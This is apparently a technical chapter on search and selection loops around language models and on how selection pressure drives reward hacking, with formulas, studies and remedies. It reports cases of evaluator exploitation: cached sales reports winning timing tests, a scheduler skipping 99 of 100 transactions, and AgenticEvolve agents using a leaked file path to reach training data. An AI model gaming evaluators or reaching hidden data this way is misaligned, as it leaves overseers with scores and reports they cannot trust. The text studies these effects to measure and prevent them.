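Here $Q_i$ is how well option *i* has done so far, $P_i$ is a prior guess at how promising it is, $n_i$ is how many times the search has visited it, *N* is the total number of visits, and *c* sets how much the search explores. The code expands the option with the highest $U_i$.

The information stored in a search tree affects how far a misleading score spreads. CMBEvolve, a cosmology package described in *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), stores a best score at each node and passes new scores back to the root. If one program gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, all its ancestors will look better too, and the search will probably use more of its budget on that branch.

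Some systems choose between actions without computing a numeric score. Rombaut found that DARS-Agent gives a language model several alternative actions and has it pick the one to pursue. Someone who searched its code for a variable called "score" could miss the selection step.

### Retry loops

A retry loop has no pool of candidates to rank. It accepts the first one that passes:

```
notes = ""
for attempt in range(limit):
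    patch = model(task + notes)
    errors = run_tests(patch)
    if no errors: return patch
    notes = notes + errors
```

Aider, a popular coding assistant, runs a style checker and the tests after each edit. If either fails, it sends the error output back to the model, up to a fixed number of times. Error messages can give the model much more information than a score would. A failed test often prints the expected value, which helps the model fix the code properly but equally helps it write a program that simply returns that value.

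Feedback can push outputs toward a higher score even if the code never compares those outputs. Zhao and colleagues put coding agents inside three outer loops. AIDE, a tree search, expands the highest-scoring version and shows the agent only the path that led to it. Autoresearch refines a single sequence of versions and keeps the best so far. Linear also refines a single sequence but returns the last version, whatever its score. With Claude Code as the agent, all three loops reached almost the same score on the visible tests, and the gap between visible and hidden test scores was 43 to 48 percentage points. Returning the last version instead of the best did not close the gap, although some of the gap reflects unfinished work. With another agent, Codex, the gap was largest under Autoresearch.

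Systems also differ in what ends the loop. Lin and colleagues distinguish workflows, in which the developer fixes the steps, from agents, which continue until the model judges the task complete or they reach a cap. When given extra computation, workflows tend to sample answers in parallel, while agents tend to take more steps. A workflow is therefore more likely to use blind selection, and an agent is more likely to use search with feedback.

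### Why feedback makes a system harder to test

Blind selection is fairly easy to study from outside. If one in fifty of the sales-report model's programs stores the report, a loop of 20 blind attempts has a 33 percent chance of producing at least one that does. A tester can learn this using only single calls to the model, by sampling many programs, timing them and seeing which the loop would select.

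Now suppose the loop adds the timing log to the prompt, and the log shows ten runs on the same sales file. The model may recognize that nine of them repeat finished work. If the chance of a stored report rises to one in five from then on, 20 attempts have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one. Testing single calls with the original prompt would not reveal the one-in-five rate, because the prompt that produces it exists only once the loop is running. The tester has to run the loop, or at least replay the prompts it builds.

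### Evolutionary program search

Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs and has the model write variations on the better ones. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, an influential early system that used a model with fixed weights. At each step, the code drew two programs from a database, favoring short ones with high scores, and labeled the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1. The code gave the model this ranking but not the scores, and had it write version 2. After about a million samples per result, the system had found, among other things, a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, larger than any previously known.

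The database consisted of "islands," populations of programs that evolved mostly separately so that one early success would not take over. The code periodically emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted them with copies of good programs from the others. This reset is a second selection step, and a reader who looks only at how the code chooses programs for the prompt will miss it.

In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to whole files of code. Their controller does roughly this:

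```
while budget remains:
    parent, examples = database.sample()
    change = model(parent, examples, their scores and outputs)
    child = apply(change, parent)
    database.add(child, evaluator(child))
return best(database)
```

Here the prompt includes numerical scores and the output of earlier programs. With these richer prompts and better models, the search needs thousands of samples instead of millions. The user marks which blocks of code the model may rewrite and supplies the evaluator separately. This limits direct editing of the evaluator, but a program can still exploit whatever the evaluator fails to check. Users can also have a language model grade qualities such as simplicity and add its grades to the scores, but this extra evaluator has its own weaknesses.

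AlphaEvolve is now also available as a cloud service. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* says that the service provides the models, the program database and the code that builds prompts. The user typically supplies the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied the system to mathematics problems. Answering all six questions may therefore require information from both the vendor and the customer.

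*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan et al., 2026) replaced the single model call with an agent that stays on each island for the whole run. Between submissions, the agent can write and run its own experiments, and it decides which earlier programs to build on, including those from other islands. A run allows 90 formal evaluations, far fewer than the thousands in AlphaEvolve. But the agent may run up to ten experiments before each submission, so a run can include up to 900 experiments, each of which might compare many variants. On two scheduling and packing tasks, the experiments improved the final programs with all three models tested.

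The winning program sometimes contained another search. Of the 90 final programs from all the methods in those tasks, four tuned their own settings each time they started, within a time limit. The count of formal evaluations does not include this tuning.

Peng and colleagues also show that a folder listing is not enough to determine whether agents can access the evaluator. They kept the evaluator out of the agent's working directory, but in an early run an error message revealed a file path, and a candidate program used it to locate the training data. The team then limited error reports to the type of error and its location. Agents in later runs still tried to reach hidden data, though an audit found no successful attempts. The code ran as ordinary programs without an operating-system sandbox, so the protection depended on rules and on that audit. A fair entry for this system would say that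 access to the evaluator was possible but not permitted.

### When the model writes the loop

In the systems above, a programmer wrote the loop. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model write much of it. Their scaffold puts a long document into a Python session as a variable, and the model writes code to examine it. That code can call a language model again:

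```
session = Python(document, ask=model)
while session has no Final:
    code = model(history)
    output = session.run(code)
    history = history + code + short_summary(output)
return session.Final
```

A scaffold can add a lot of ability. On a test that requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 without a scaffold and 58 with one that let its code hand pieces of the task to a smaller model. The score rose to 76 when those calls could make further calls, up to three levels deep.

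The six questions get a strange set of answers here, because the scaffold contains no evaluator and keeps no candidates. Yet the model has everything it needs to build a selection step. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) prints a prompt for such a system, which offers functions for calling a model once, in parallel batches or recursively. With these, a model could write:

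```
drafts = ask_many([question] * 200)
grades = ask_many(["Rate this answer: " + d for d in drafts])
Final = the draft with the highest grade
```

That is best-of-200 with a language model as the evaluator, and it appears nowhere in the source code. To find it, someone has to read the programs the model wrote during actual runs. Finding a search that happens entirely in the model's text also requires reading what the model wrote. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, cites work from 2023 in which a fixed prompt was enough to make a model explore alternatives much like a breadth-first search, without any control code.

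A limit on total work has to count every call at every level, not just turns of the outer loop, because one turn can launch any number of calls. Zhang and colleagues list exploding costs as a possible side effect and describe guardrails for these systems as underexplored. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the experiments with other models, found that deeper recursion could produce redundant calls and sharply increase the number of tokens.

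Zhang (2026), in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, argues that the line between model and scaffold is blurring. On this view, a language model is any probabilistic function from text to text, including a scaffold that takes a prompt and returns an answer. The definition is coherent and fits how companies sell products, since a customer who buys access to "a model" may be getting many model calls and a selection step. Distinguishing the model from the scaffold is still useful for safety analysis, because the scaffold is the part people can read. However, training can build the tendency to write loops into a model's weights, as Zhang and colleagues did when they trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a larger model using their scaffold.

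### Selection by people

Some loops are in no program because people run them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention that for some problems they ran several experiments to get the best reported result. This is a normal way to use a random search, but it adds an outer best-of-*n* around everything else. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, write the score that survives as

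$$\mathcal{B}_k(t) = \max_{1\le i\le k}\;\max_{1\le s\le t} f(x_{i,s}),$$

where *k* is the number of separate runs, *t* is the number of attempts in each, and $f(x_{i,s})$ is the score of attempt *s* in run *i*. The scaffold's code contains the inner maximum. The outer one may exist only in a researcher's notes.

One study ran three evolutionary search methods 40 times each on several tasks. In one task, programs had to schedule 100 database transactions as quickly as possible. The best program from one method, AdaEvolve, scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. It scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99, which the evaluator's validity check failed to catch. Only two of the 40 runs found this exploit. With the same model, scaffold and evaluator, a developer who did one run would have had a 5 percent chance of encountering it, and one who kept the best of ten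 would have had a 44 percent chance.

People may also change the search between runs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and adjusting what the system rewarded. These adjustments often improve the evaluator, because the experts notice an invalid solution and fix the gap that allowed it. But they can only fix gaps they notice, so the remaining exploits will tend to be ones that look right to an expert.

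Resubmitting to a leaderboard has a similar effect. Suppose a team submits an agent to a benchmark with hidden questions, reads its score, changes a prompt and submits again. The questions stay hidden, but the team is now using the score to select a version of the agent, though it might still call the test held-out. Readers can't tell from the final score alone whether it came from the first submission or the fiftieth. AgenticEvolve handles this well by counting every submission against the budget, including those that fail.

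### The sales-report agent, filled in

Suppose the company's engineer sets up the sales-report agent to run for 40 rounds. In each round, the model has up to three attempts to write a new version of the program that passes the tests, and it gets the errors when a version fails. A timer measures each version that passes, and the timing log goes into the next prompt. The engineer starts five such runs overnight and installs the fastest program in the morning.

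| Question | Repair loop | Speed loop | Engineer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What generates candidates? | The model, from the failed version and its errors | The model, from the fastest version so far and the timing log | Five complete runs of the speed loop |
| What scores them? | The company's tests | A script that averages ten runs on one sales file | The same average |
| What survives? | The first version that passes | The fastest version that passed | The fastest of the five winners |
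| What does the model see of the score? | The full error text | All ten times and their average | Nothing, unless the engineer edits the prompt |
| Can it affect the evaluator? | Yes, if the test files are in a folder it can edit | It can't edit the script, but its program can leave files that later timed runs read | Yes, because the same leftover files distort the averages that the engineer compares |
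| What ends the loop? | A pass, or three tries | 40 rounds | Five runs, or more if the engineer is disappointed |

Someone who read only the speed loop would count 40 versions, but the whole system can time 200 and call the model 600 times. The table also shows the flaw before anything has gone wrong. Nobody gave the model access to the timing script, but the programs it writes share a disk with later timed runs. The engineer could remove that connection by clearing the disk and restarting the program before each timed run.

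## How to calculate the pressure that selection puts on a score

The sales-report agent can time 200 programs in one night, but the number of attempts is a crude measure of pressure, because a second attempt changes what the company is likely to install far more than a two-hundredth does. A better measure is how far selection moves the outputs from what the model would write in a single call. For blind selection, such as best-of-*n*, calculating this takes one line of arithmetic. The effect of the same pressure on quality is harder to calculate because it depends on the evaluator's mistakes.

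### KL divergence and the best-of-*n* bound

Researchers usually measure the shift as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take an output that the loop might return, divide the loop's probability of returning it by the model's probability of writing it in one call, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over everything the loop returns:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

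Here π is the loop's distribution over outputs and π₀ is the model's. The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A loop that changes nothing has a divergence of 0, and one that makes everything it returns ten times as likely has a divergence of 2.3 nats.

For best-of-*n*, let *u* be the chance that a fresh output from the model would score lower than a given output. A single call is equally likely to land anywhere between *u* = 0 and *u* = 1. The best of *n* outputs falls below some value of *u* only if all *n* do, so its probability density is $nu^{n-1}$, which is also the ratio inside the logarithm. Among winners, ln *u* averages −1/*n*. This gives

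$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n + (n-1)\cdot\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The result is 1.84 nats for *n* = 16, 3.62 for *n* = 100 and 5.91 for *n* = 1,000. At these sizes, making ten times as many attempts adds about 2.3 nats.

The derivation assumes that no two outputs tie. When a model can repeat itself, the formula gives only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*. For example, if a model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, selecting from a hundred attempts can at most make one answer certain. The pressure is then at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.62.

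A cruder bound is often more useful for safety. Best-of-*n* can make any kind of output at most *n* times as likely, because the loop can only return something it sampled. If a model writes a program that deletes the company's files once in a million calls, a best-of-100 loop will return such a program at most once in 10,000 runs, however high the evaluator scores it. If the model writes one once in fifty calls, the bound is above 1 and so doesn't limit the probability at all.

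Neither bound depends on the evaluator's accuracy. Best-of-100 applies 3.62 nats of pressure whether the evaluator is perfect or broken, so KL doesn't measure the damage that pressure does.

### Gao's law

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as selection pressure rises. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "true" reward, because human ratings would have cost too much. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and selected outputs by the proxies' scores. As the pressure rose, the true reward increased, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Overoptimization means selecting so hard on a proxy score that true quality levels off or falls.

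For best-of-*n*, the true reward fitted a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how soon the evaluator's errors offset that improvement. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested its predictions with a run up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

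With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats, or about 147 attempts. Raising β to 0.5 would move the peak to about six attempts and halve its height.

The peak is quite flat. With β = 0.25, 16 attempts give 90 percent of the maximum, 1,000 still give 95 percent, and 60,000 give 66 percent. Best-of-*n* overoptimizes slowly because its KL grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Someone who doubles the number of attempts and sees no harm therefore learns very little about the evaluator.

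More surprisingly, outputs from a 6-billion-parameter model and a 1.2-billion-parameter model peaked at almost the same KL. The larger model started out better and gained less from selection, but it did not exploit the reward model more than the smaller one did. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately and that the law might fail for models that could. They also noted that the law does not account for any gap between what the raters preferred and what people actually wanted.

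### What later work changed

Later experiments support the general shape of the curve more than the exact formula. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning fits $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$ rather than the best-of-*n* law, which is quadratic in *d*. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits training methods with no separate reward model, but a quadratic fitted their data about equally well.

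The 2022 law says little about how α and β depend on the evaluator's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled this gap. If a reward model learns from *M* comparisons between pairs of outputs, and selection has a budget of *K* nats, they show that the best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}.$$

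Whichever quantity is smaller sets the limit. To test the part about data, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its preferences. They then selected from up to 8,192 outputs for each of 128 prompts. The highest true reward each proxy could reach followed √(ln *M*) with an R² of 0.992. Plain ln *M* fit nearly as well, with an R² of 0.990, so this test hardly separates the two, but it clearly rules out growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*.

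Collecting more data is therefore an inefficient defense. In the simple formula, 500 times as many comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 40 percent. The theory also suggests that *n* should grow at most in proportion to the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt, and perhaps only in proportion to the square root of that number.

Aouad and colleagues' formula levels off where Gao's turns down. In their proof, the proxy is the average true reward given everything the comparisons reveal, so it already includes a discount for outputs with little evidence behind them. Selecting harder on it therefore never lowers expected quality. Real reward models' scores don't include this discount, and several of the remedies below try to add it afterward.

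### Why the winner disappoints

Even an evaluator whose errors average zero will, on average, overrate the output it selects. Suppose each output's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the winner of a best-of-100 loop scores about 2.51 × √2 = 3.55 on average.

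Gao and colleagues give the share of a score that is real:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}=s] = s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

Quality and error have equal variances here, so the winner's true quality is about 1.77, half its score. If the error had twice the standard deviation of quality, the winner would score 5.61 and its true quality would be 1.12. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

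| Attempts | KL (nats) | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true quality, normal errors | True reward in Gao's law (α = 1, β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.95 |

In the normal case, the winner is always worse than its score suggests, but always better than the winner of a smaller draw. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed must come from some other kind of error, which can arise in at least three ways.

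**A flaw at the top of the range.** The sales-report model stores its report in one of every fifty programs, and these programs score highest. Suppose a genuine program is worth its percentile *u*, while a stored report is worth nothing. The expected worth of the best-of-*n* winner is then

$$\int_0^{0.98} u\cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}\,(0.98)^{\,n+1}.$$

One attempt is worth 0.48 on average, and the best choice of *n* is seven, worth 0.74. Fifty attempts are worth 0.35, less than one attempt, and 200 are worth 0.02. The evaluator ranks 98 percent of the programs perfectly in this example, so it would look excellent on most ordinary checks of its accuracy.

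**Wrong answers with more widely scattered scores.** Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-*n* as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score better on average but wrong answers vary more, selection helps at first and eventually picks a wrong answer almost every time. The two maxima cross at roughly

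$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If the means are one point apart and $\sigma_c$ = 1, this happens at about seven attempts when $\sigma_w$ = 1.5 and at about 3,000 when $\sigma_w$ = 1.25. The formula is too sensitive to $\sigma_w$ to forecast well, but it shows that overoptimization can occur even with normally distributed scores if the errors depend on whether the answer is right.

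**Heavy-tailed errors.** A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when quality and error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the average quality of outputs above a score threshold approaches the model's ordinary average as the threshold rises, so the gain from selection shrinks to zero. If the error instead has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

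With normal errors, a very high score most likely comes from a fairly good output with a fairly large positive error, but with heavy-tailed errors it most likely comes from an ordinary output with one enormous error. For example, suppose quality is standard normal and the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*², for *x* of at least 1. Expected quality is then about 0.3 for an output that scores 10 and about 0.03 for one that scores 100, so making more attempts to find a higher score in this range leads to outputs with lower expected quality.

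Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the reward itself is heavy-tailed, a system can reach any average reward while keeping its KL divergence from the model arbitrarily small. It only needs to produce, very rarely, an output that the evaluator enormously overrates. So a small KL divergence does not guarantee that the evaluator's errors have little effect.

It isn't clear how common this is. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one on 16,000 outputs from a chat model, and found scores that looked mostly normal. They also searched directly for text that would fool one of the reward models. The best example was so unlikely that using it 1 percent of the time would require over 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

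Some evaluators are scripts rather than reward models. If a script reports speedup as a ratio, the score has no upper limit, and a program that skips a 60-second job and finishes in a thousandth of a second would score 60,000. Capping the score, as the formula 1 − *T*/*B* does, removes the heavy tail, but the stored report can still win because an exploit only has to score higher than the honest programs.

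### When a loop accepts the first pass

A retry loop doesn't compare scores, so its risk depends on how often the evaluator passes something it shouldn't. Suppose each independent try has a chance *p* of producing a real solution and a chance *f* of producing a false pass, meaning a wrong answer that the evaluator accepts. Any one try ends the loop with probability *p* + *f*. Within *k* tries, the loop accepts something with probability

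$$1-(1-p-f)^k,$$

and the share of acceptances that are false is

$$\frac{f}{p+f}.$$

The second expression does not contain *k*, so more tries do not change the ratio of real to false solutions. They do raise the number of tasks that appear solved.

Suppose a hard task has *p* = 0.001 and its test suite has *f* = 0.01, so the suite passes one in a hundred wrong programs. With up to 100 tries per task, the loop accepts a program for about 67 percent of such tasks, and 91 percent of the accepted programs are wrong. About 61 percent of the tasks therefore get a false solution, 6 percent get a real one and 33 percent get none. If the suite had no false passes, the loop would solve 9.5 percent of the tasks, because it would never stop at a wrong program before reaching a correct one.

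An evaluator's error rate, *f*, should be judged against the model's success rate, *p*. If *p* = 0.001, an evaluator that errs once in a hundred tries is too unreliable for most acceptances to be real. For 90 percent of them to be real, *f* would have to be about one in 9,000. The pressure also rises as the task gets harder, because *p* falls. Accepted outputs are −ln(*p* + *f*) nats from the model's usual ones, whatever the limit on tries, which is 4.5 nats when *p* = 0.001 and *f* = 0.01.

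*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured false passes on real programs. It used the basic tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, to decide which programs to accept, then ran the accepted programs through a much larger set of tests. Weaker models produced false passes more often. Even with unlimited tries against the basic tests, some of them would still have been less accurate than a single answer from GPT-4o, a strong model at the time.

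In their data, the share of false passes increased with the number of tries. This seems to contradict the formula, but it happened because the tasks differed in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with *p* = 0.5, and half are hard, with *p* = 0.001, while *f* is 0.01 for both. After one try, about 4 percent of the accepted programs are wrong. After 100 tries, 38 percent are wrong, because the loop finishes nearly all the easy tasks early and spends the remaining tries on hard ones.

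Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to false passes. A try is worth making only if *p* times the benefit of a real solution exceeds *f* times the penalty for a false one. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even with free computing. For some models and tasks, the best number was zero. The effect was much milder for other model families when the penalty was low, and the researchers could not explain why.

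Most of the wrong programs had ordinary bugs. One converted decimals to whole numbers, which the basic tests never checked, and another crashed on an empty list. A loop could collect wrong programs that passed the tests even if no model was trying to exploit them.

These models are old and HumanEval tasks are easy by current standards, but a stronger model does not by itself remove the problem. It raises *p* on old tasks, and people then give it harder ones. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues found a gap between results on visible and hidden tests, which shows that passing the available tests can still be a poor guide to whether a large program is correct.

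### Choosing a smaller *n*

The simplest remedy for overoptimization is to stop before true reward peaks, which requires knowing roughly where the peak is. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for best-of-*n* with a fixed evaluator and no ties, average true reward has at most one turning point as *n* grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem therefore allows steady improvement, although they describe reward hacking as inevitable for methods of this kind. It also implies that a search for the best *n* will not run into several separate peaks.

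The HedgeTune method uses a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true rewards to solve for the *n* at which more selection stops increasing the true reward. The true rewards may come from people or from a reward model that takes too much compute to use every time.

An engineer can get much the same information by counting. Score a batch of *N* outputs with the loop's evaluator, check them with something better, and rank them from lowest to highest by the loop's score. The output in place *i* wins a random draw of *n* if the other *n* − 1 all come from the *i* − 1 below it, which has probability

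$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

Averaging the results of the better checks with these weights gives an estimate of true quality for every *n* up to *N*. Gao and colleagues used this kind of estimator to draw their curves without repeating the experiment for each *n*. A thousand sales-report programs would contain about 20 stored reports, enough to show the problem clearly, but would probably contain no example of an exploit that turns up once in 100,000 programs.

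Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no true rewards. It splits the scores into two bell curves, treats the group with the higher average as correct and calculates *n*\* from the result. This is risky here because the stored reports form a tight group near the top of the sales-report scores, and the rule could easily classify them as correct.

### Selecting less greedily

Another approach weakens the selection without reducing the number of attempts. In Soft Best-of-*n*, the code picks each candidate with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where *r* is its score. The choice is random when λ is zero and approaches ordinary best-of-*n* as λ grows. Khalaf and colleagues also introduced Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of attempts at random around a chosen average. It comes within 0.007 nats of the theoretically best trade-off between proxy score and KL, with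 only one setting to tune.

In one experiment, the proxy agreed with the true reward except on the top 5 percent of outputs, where a higher score meant lower quality. A well-chosen λ gave about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n* once there were around 50 attempts. When a trained proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which effectively ignores the evaluator. Both results depend on having true rewards to tune λ.

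Other methods penalize candidates for being unusual, because an evaluator can badly misjudge rare outputs and still have a low average error on the model's ordinary outputs, the most common measure of its accuracy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen. Suppose an evaluator's root-mean-square error is ε. It can misjudge an output that the model writes with probability 3/*N* by as much as ε√(*N*/3) without raising its overall error above ε, and a loop with *N* attempts has about a 95 percent chance of sampling that output.

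With ε = 0.1 and 300 attempts, the evaluator could overrate a one-in-a-hundred output by a full point. In a bad case like this, the loss from best-of-*N* is at least about 0.17 × ε√*N*, which grows with the number of attempts, *N*. Huang and colleagues propose a version of best-of-*N* that limits how much selection can raise the probability of rare outputs.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that this makes best-of-*N* look worse than it usually is. They note that well-tuned best-of-*N* mostly did better in practice than the more complicated method. They explain this by arguing that average reward is the wrong measure for many tasks, since people train and test reward models by comparing pairs of outputs. They instead use the win rate, which is the chance that the selected output is truly better than a fresh one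 from the model, with ties counting as half. They prove that best-of-*N* with a well-chosen *N* achieves the best possible win rate if the evaluator usually ranks pairs correctly.

The two results are compatible because they count failures differently. Under the win rate, a slightly clumsy program and a program that wipes a disk each lose one comparison. Under average reward, wiping the disk can count as a loss a thousand times larger. The win rate is reasonable for chat responses, but it seems a poor choice for agents whose worst actions do serious harm. Sriraman and Block also accept that too large an *N* still leads to reward hacking under the win rate. They propose their own penalty on rare outputs, which provably keeps the win rate from falling as *N* grows.

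Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, show that a KL penalty of this general type is equivalent to assuming the worst about the reward within a limited range of errors. They cite a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-*n* got worse beyond 16 attempts. A quarter of the training labels in that experiment were wrong, which is about the rate at which human raters disagree. In Ichihara and colleagues' own tests, a simple penalty based on sentence length did at least as well as the more elaborate penalties, perhaps because much of the reward model's error was related to length.

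Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply the penalty to each output separately. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. On unusual answers the predictions are worse, and the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the score:

$$\text{cautious score} = \text{score} - \lambda\cdot\text{prediction error}$$

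The test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a small Llama model. Selecting by the reward model alone reached a peak accuracy of 79.3 percent, which fell to 71.5 percent at 512 attempts. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6 percent and was still 81.1 percent at 512. On a set of unrelated reasoning problems, accuracy with the reward model alone fell from 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent, while the combined score ended at 11.0 percent. The penalty alone achieved 22.1 percent, so including the reward model apparently made selection worse on those problems.

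All these penalties count against unusual outputs. This is sensible for school mathematics, where a strange answer is usually wrong. But the goal of a search for a record-breaking algorithm is an output the model almost never writes, so a strong penalty might remove the discoveries along with the exploits. The penalties would also do little about an exploit the model uses often, because the evaluator would be misjudging a typical output.

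### Where the formulas stop applying

The best-of-*n* bound assumes that the code compares finished outputs, all written from the same prompt. Tree search also compares unfinished outputs, and can apply far more pressure with the same number of model calls. In the earlier example, the code sampled 50 continuations at each of a plan's 20 steps. Each choice can contribute up to ln 50 − 49/50 = 2.93 nats, so the 20 choices together can contribute up to 58.6 nats. A best-of-1,000 loop that scores only complete plans makes the same number of calls and reaches 5.91 nats. It would need around 10²⁶ plans to match the tree search.

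The tree can still be measured on the same scale because the scores only decide which branches survive. Feedback in the prompt also changes the model's own distribution. In the earlier example, the timing log made a stored report ten times more likely before the code had selected anything. A blind loop would need at least ten attempts to match that increase. A more revealing log could have a much larger effect, and *n* does not limit it.

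A limit on the length of the feedback doesn't help much either. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that capping prompt length does not usefully bound KL, because one line can change a model's behavior completely and a long addition may hardly matter. In one production system that Wahi describes, an automatic change to a prompt raised a judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt used words that the judge favored, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

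Wahi also distinguishes a single selection from repeated adaptation to the same evaluator. A best-of-*n* call keeps nothing from earlier calls, so its risk is the same on the thousandth task as on the first. A loop that saves notes, prompts or programs, however, can carry an exploit from one round to the next. If people repair the evaluator in the meantime, the curve an engineer measured last month may no longer describe the system.

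The retry formula fails for a similar reason, since *p* and *f* change from one try to the next. If error messages raise the hard task's *p* from 0.001 to 0.05 and leave *f* at 0.01, false passes drop from 91 percent to 17 percent of acceptances on that try. If the messages mainly help the model pass the tests without solving the task, raising *f* to 0.05 and *p* only to 0.002, the false share rises to 96 percent. You can't tell from the number of tries whether feedback has made the loop more or less trustworthy.

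We also can't use KL to rank different methods by danger. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, since training can change a model in many ways that have nothing to do with the reward. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can matter a great deal. The formulas are most reliable for comparing settings of one blind loop that uses one evaluator.

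For the sales-report agent, 200 blind attempts would give a divergence of 4.30 nats from a single call. The divergence could be much larger with the timing log in the agent's prompts.

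## How to measure the capability a scaffold adds, and whether safety evaluations count it

A loop can greatly change a model's outputs without making the system better at its task. To measure what a scaffold adds, evaluators have to run the same weights in several scaffolds and compare the results on tasks with reliable answers. This is part of elicitation, in which evaluators try to bring out the most a model can do, because a dangerous model can look harmless if it is elicited badly.

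### A fair comparison

A fair comparison uses the same weights throughout, with the same setting for how long the model reasons. Every scaffold gets the same tasks and the same budget, and attempts each task several times, because two runs of one agent can differ a lot. Write *A(s, b)* for the share of tasks that the model solves in scaffold *s* with budget *b*. The capability that *s* adds over a simple loop $s_0$ is

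$$A(s,b) - A(s_0,b),$$

and the most that the testers have elicited from the weights is

$$\max_s A(s,b).$$

A safety evaluation should usually report the maximum result across scaffolds, since someone who wants to misuse a model will look for the scaffold that works. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the same advice for measuring the most a system can do. Testers who want to predict ordinary use should instead test only with the scaffold that customers will have.

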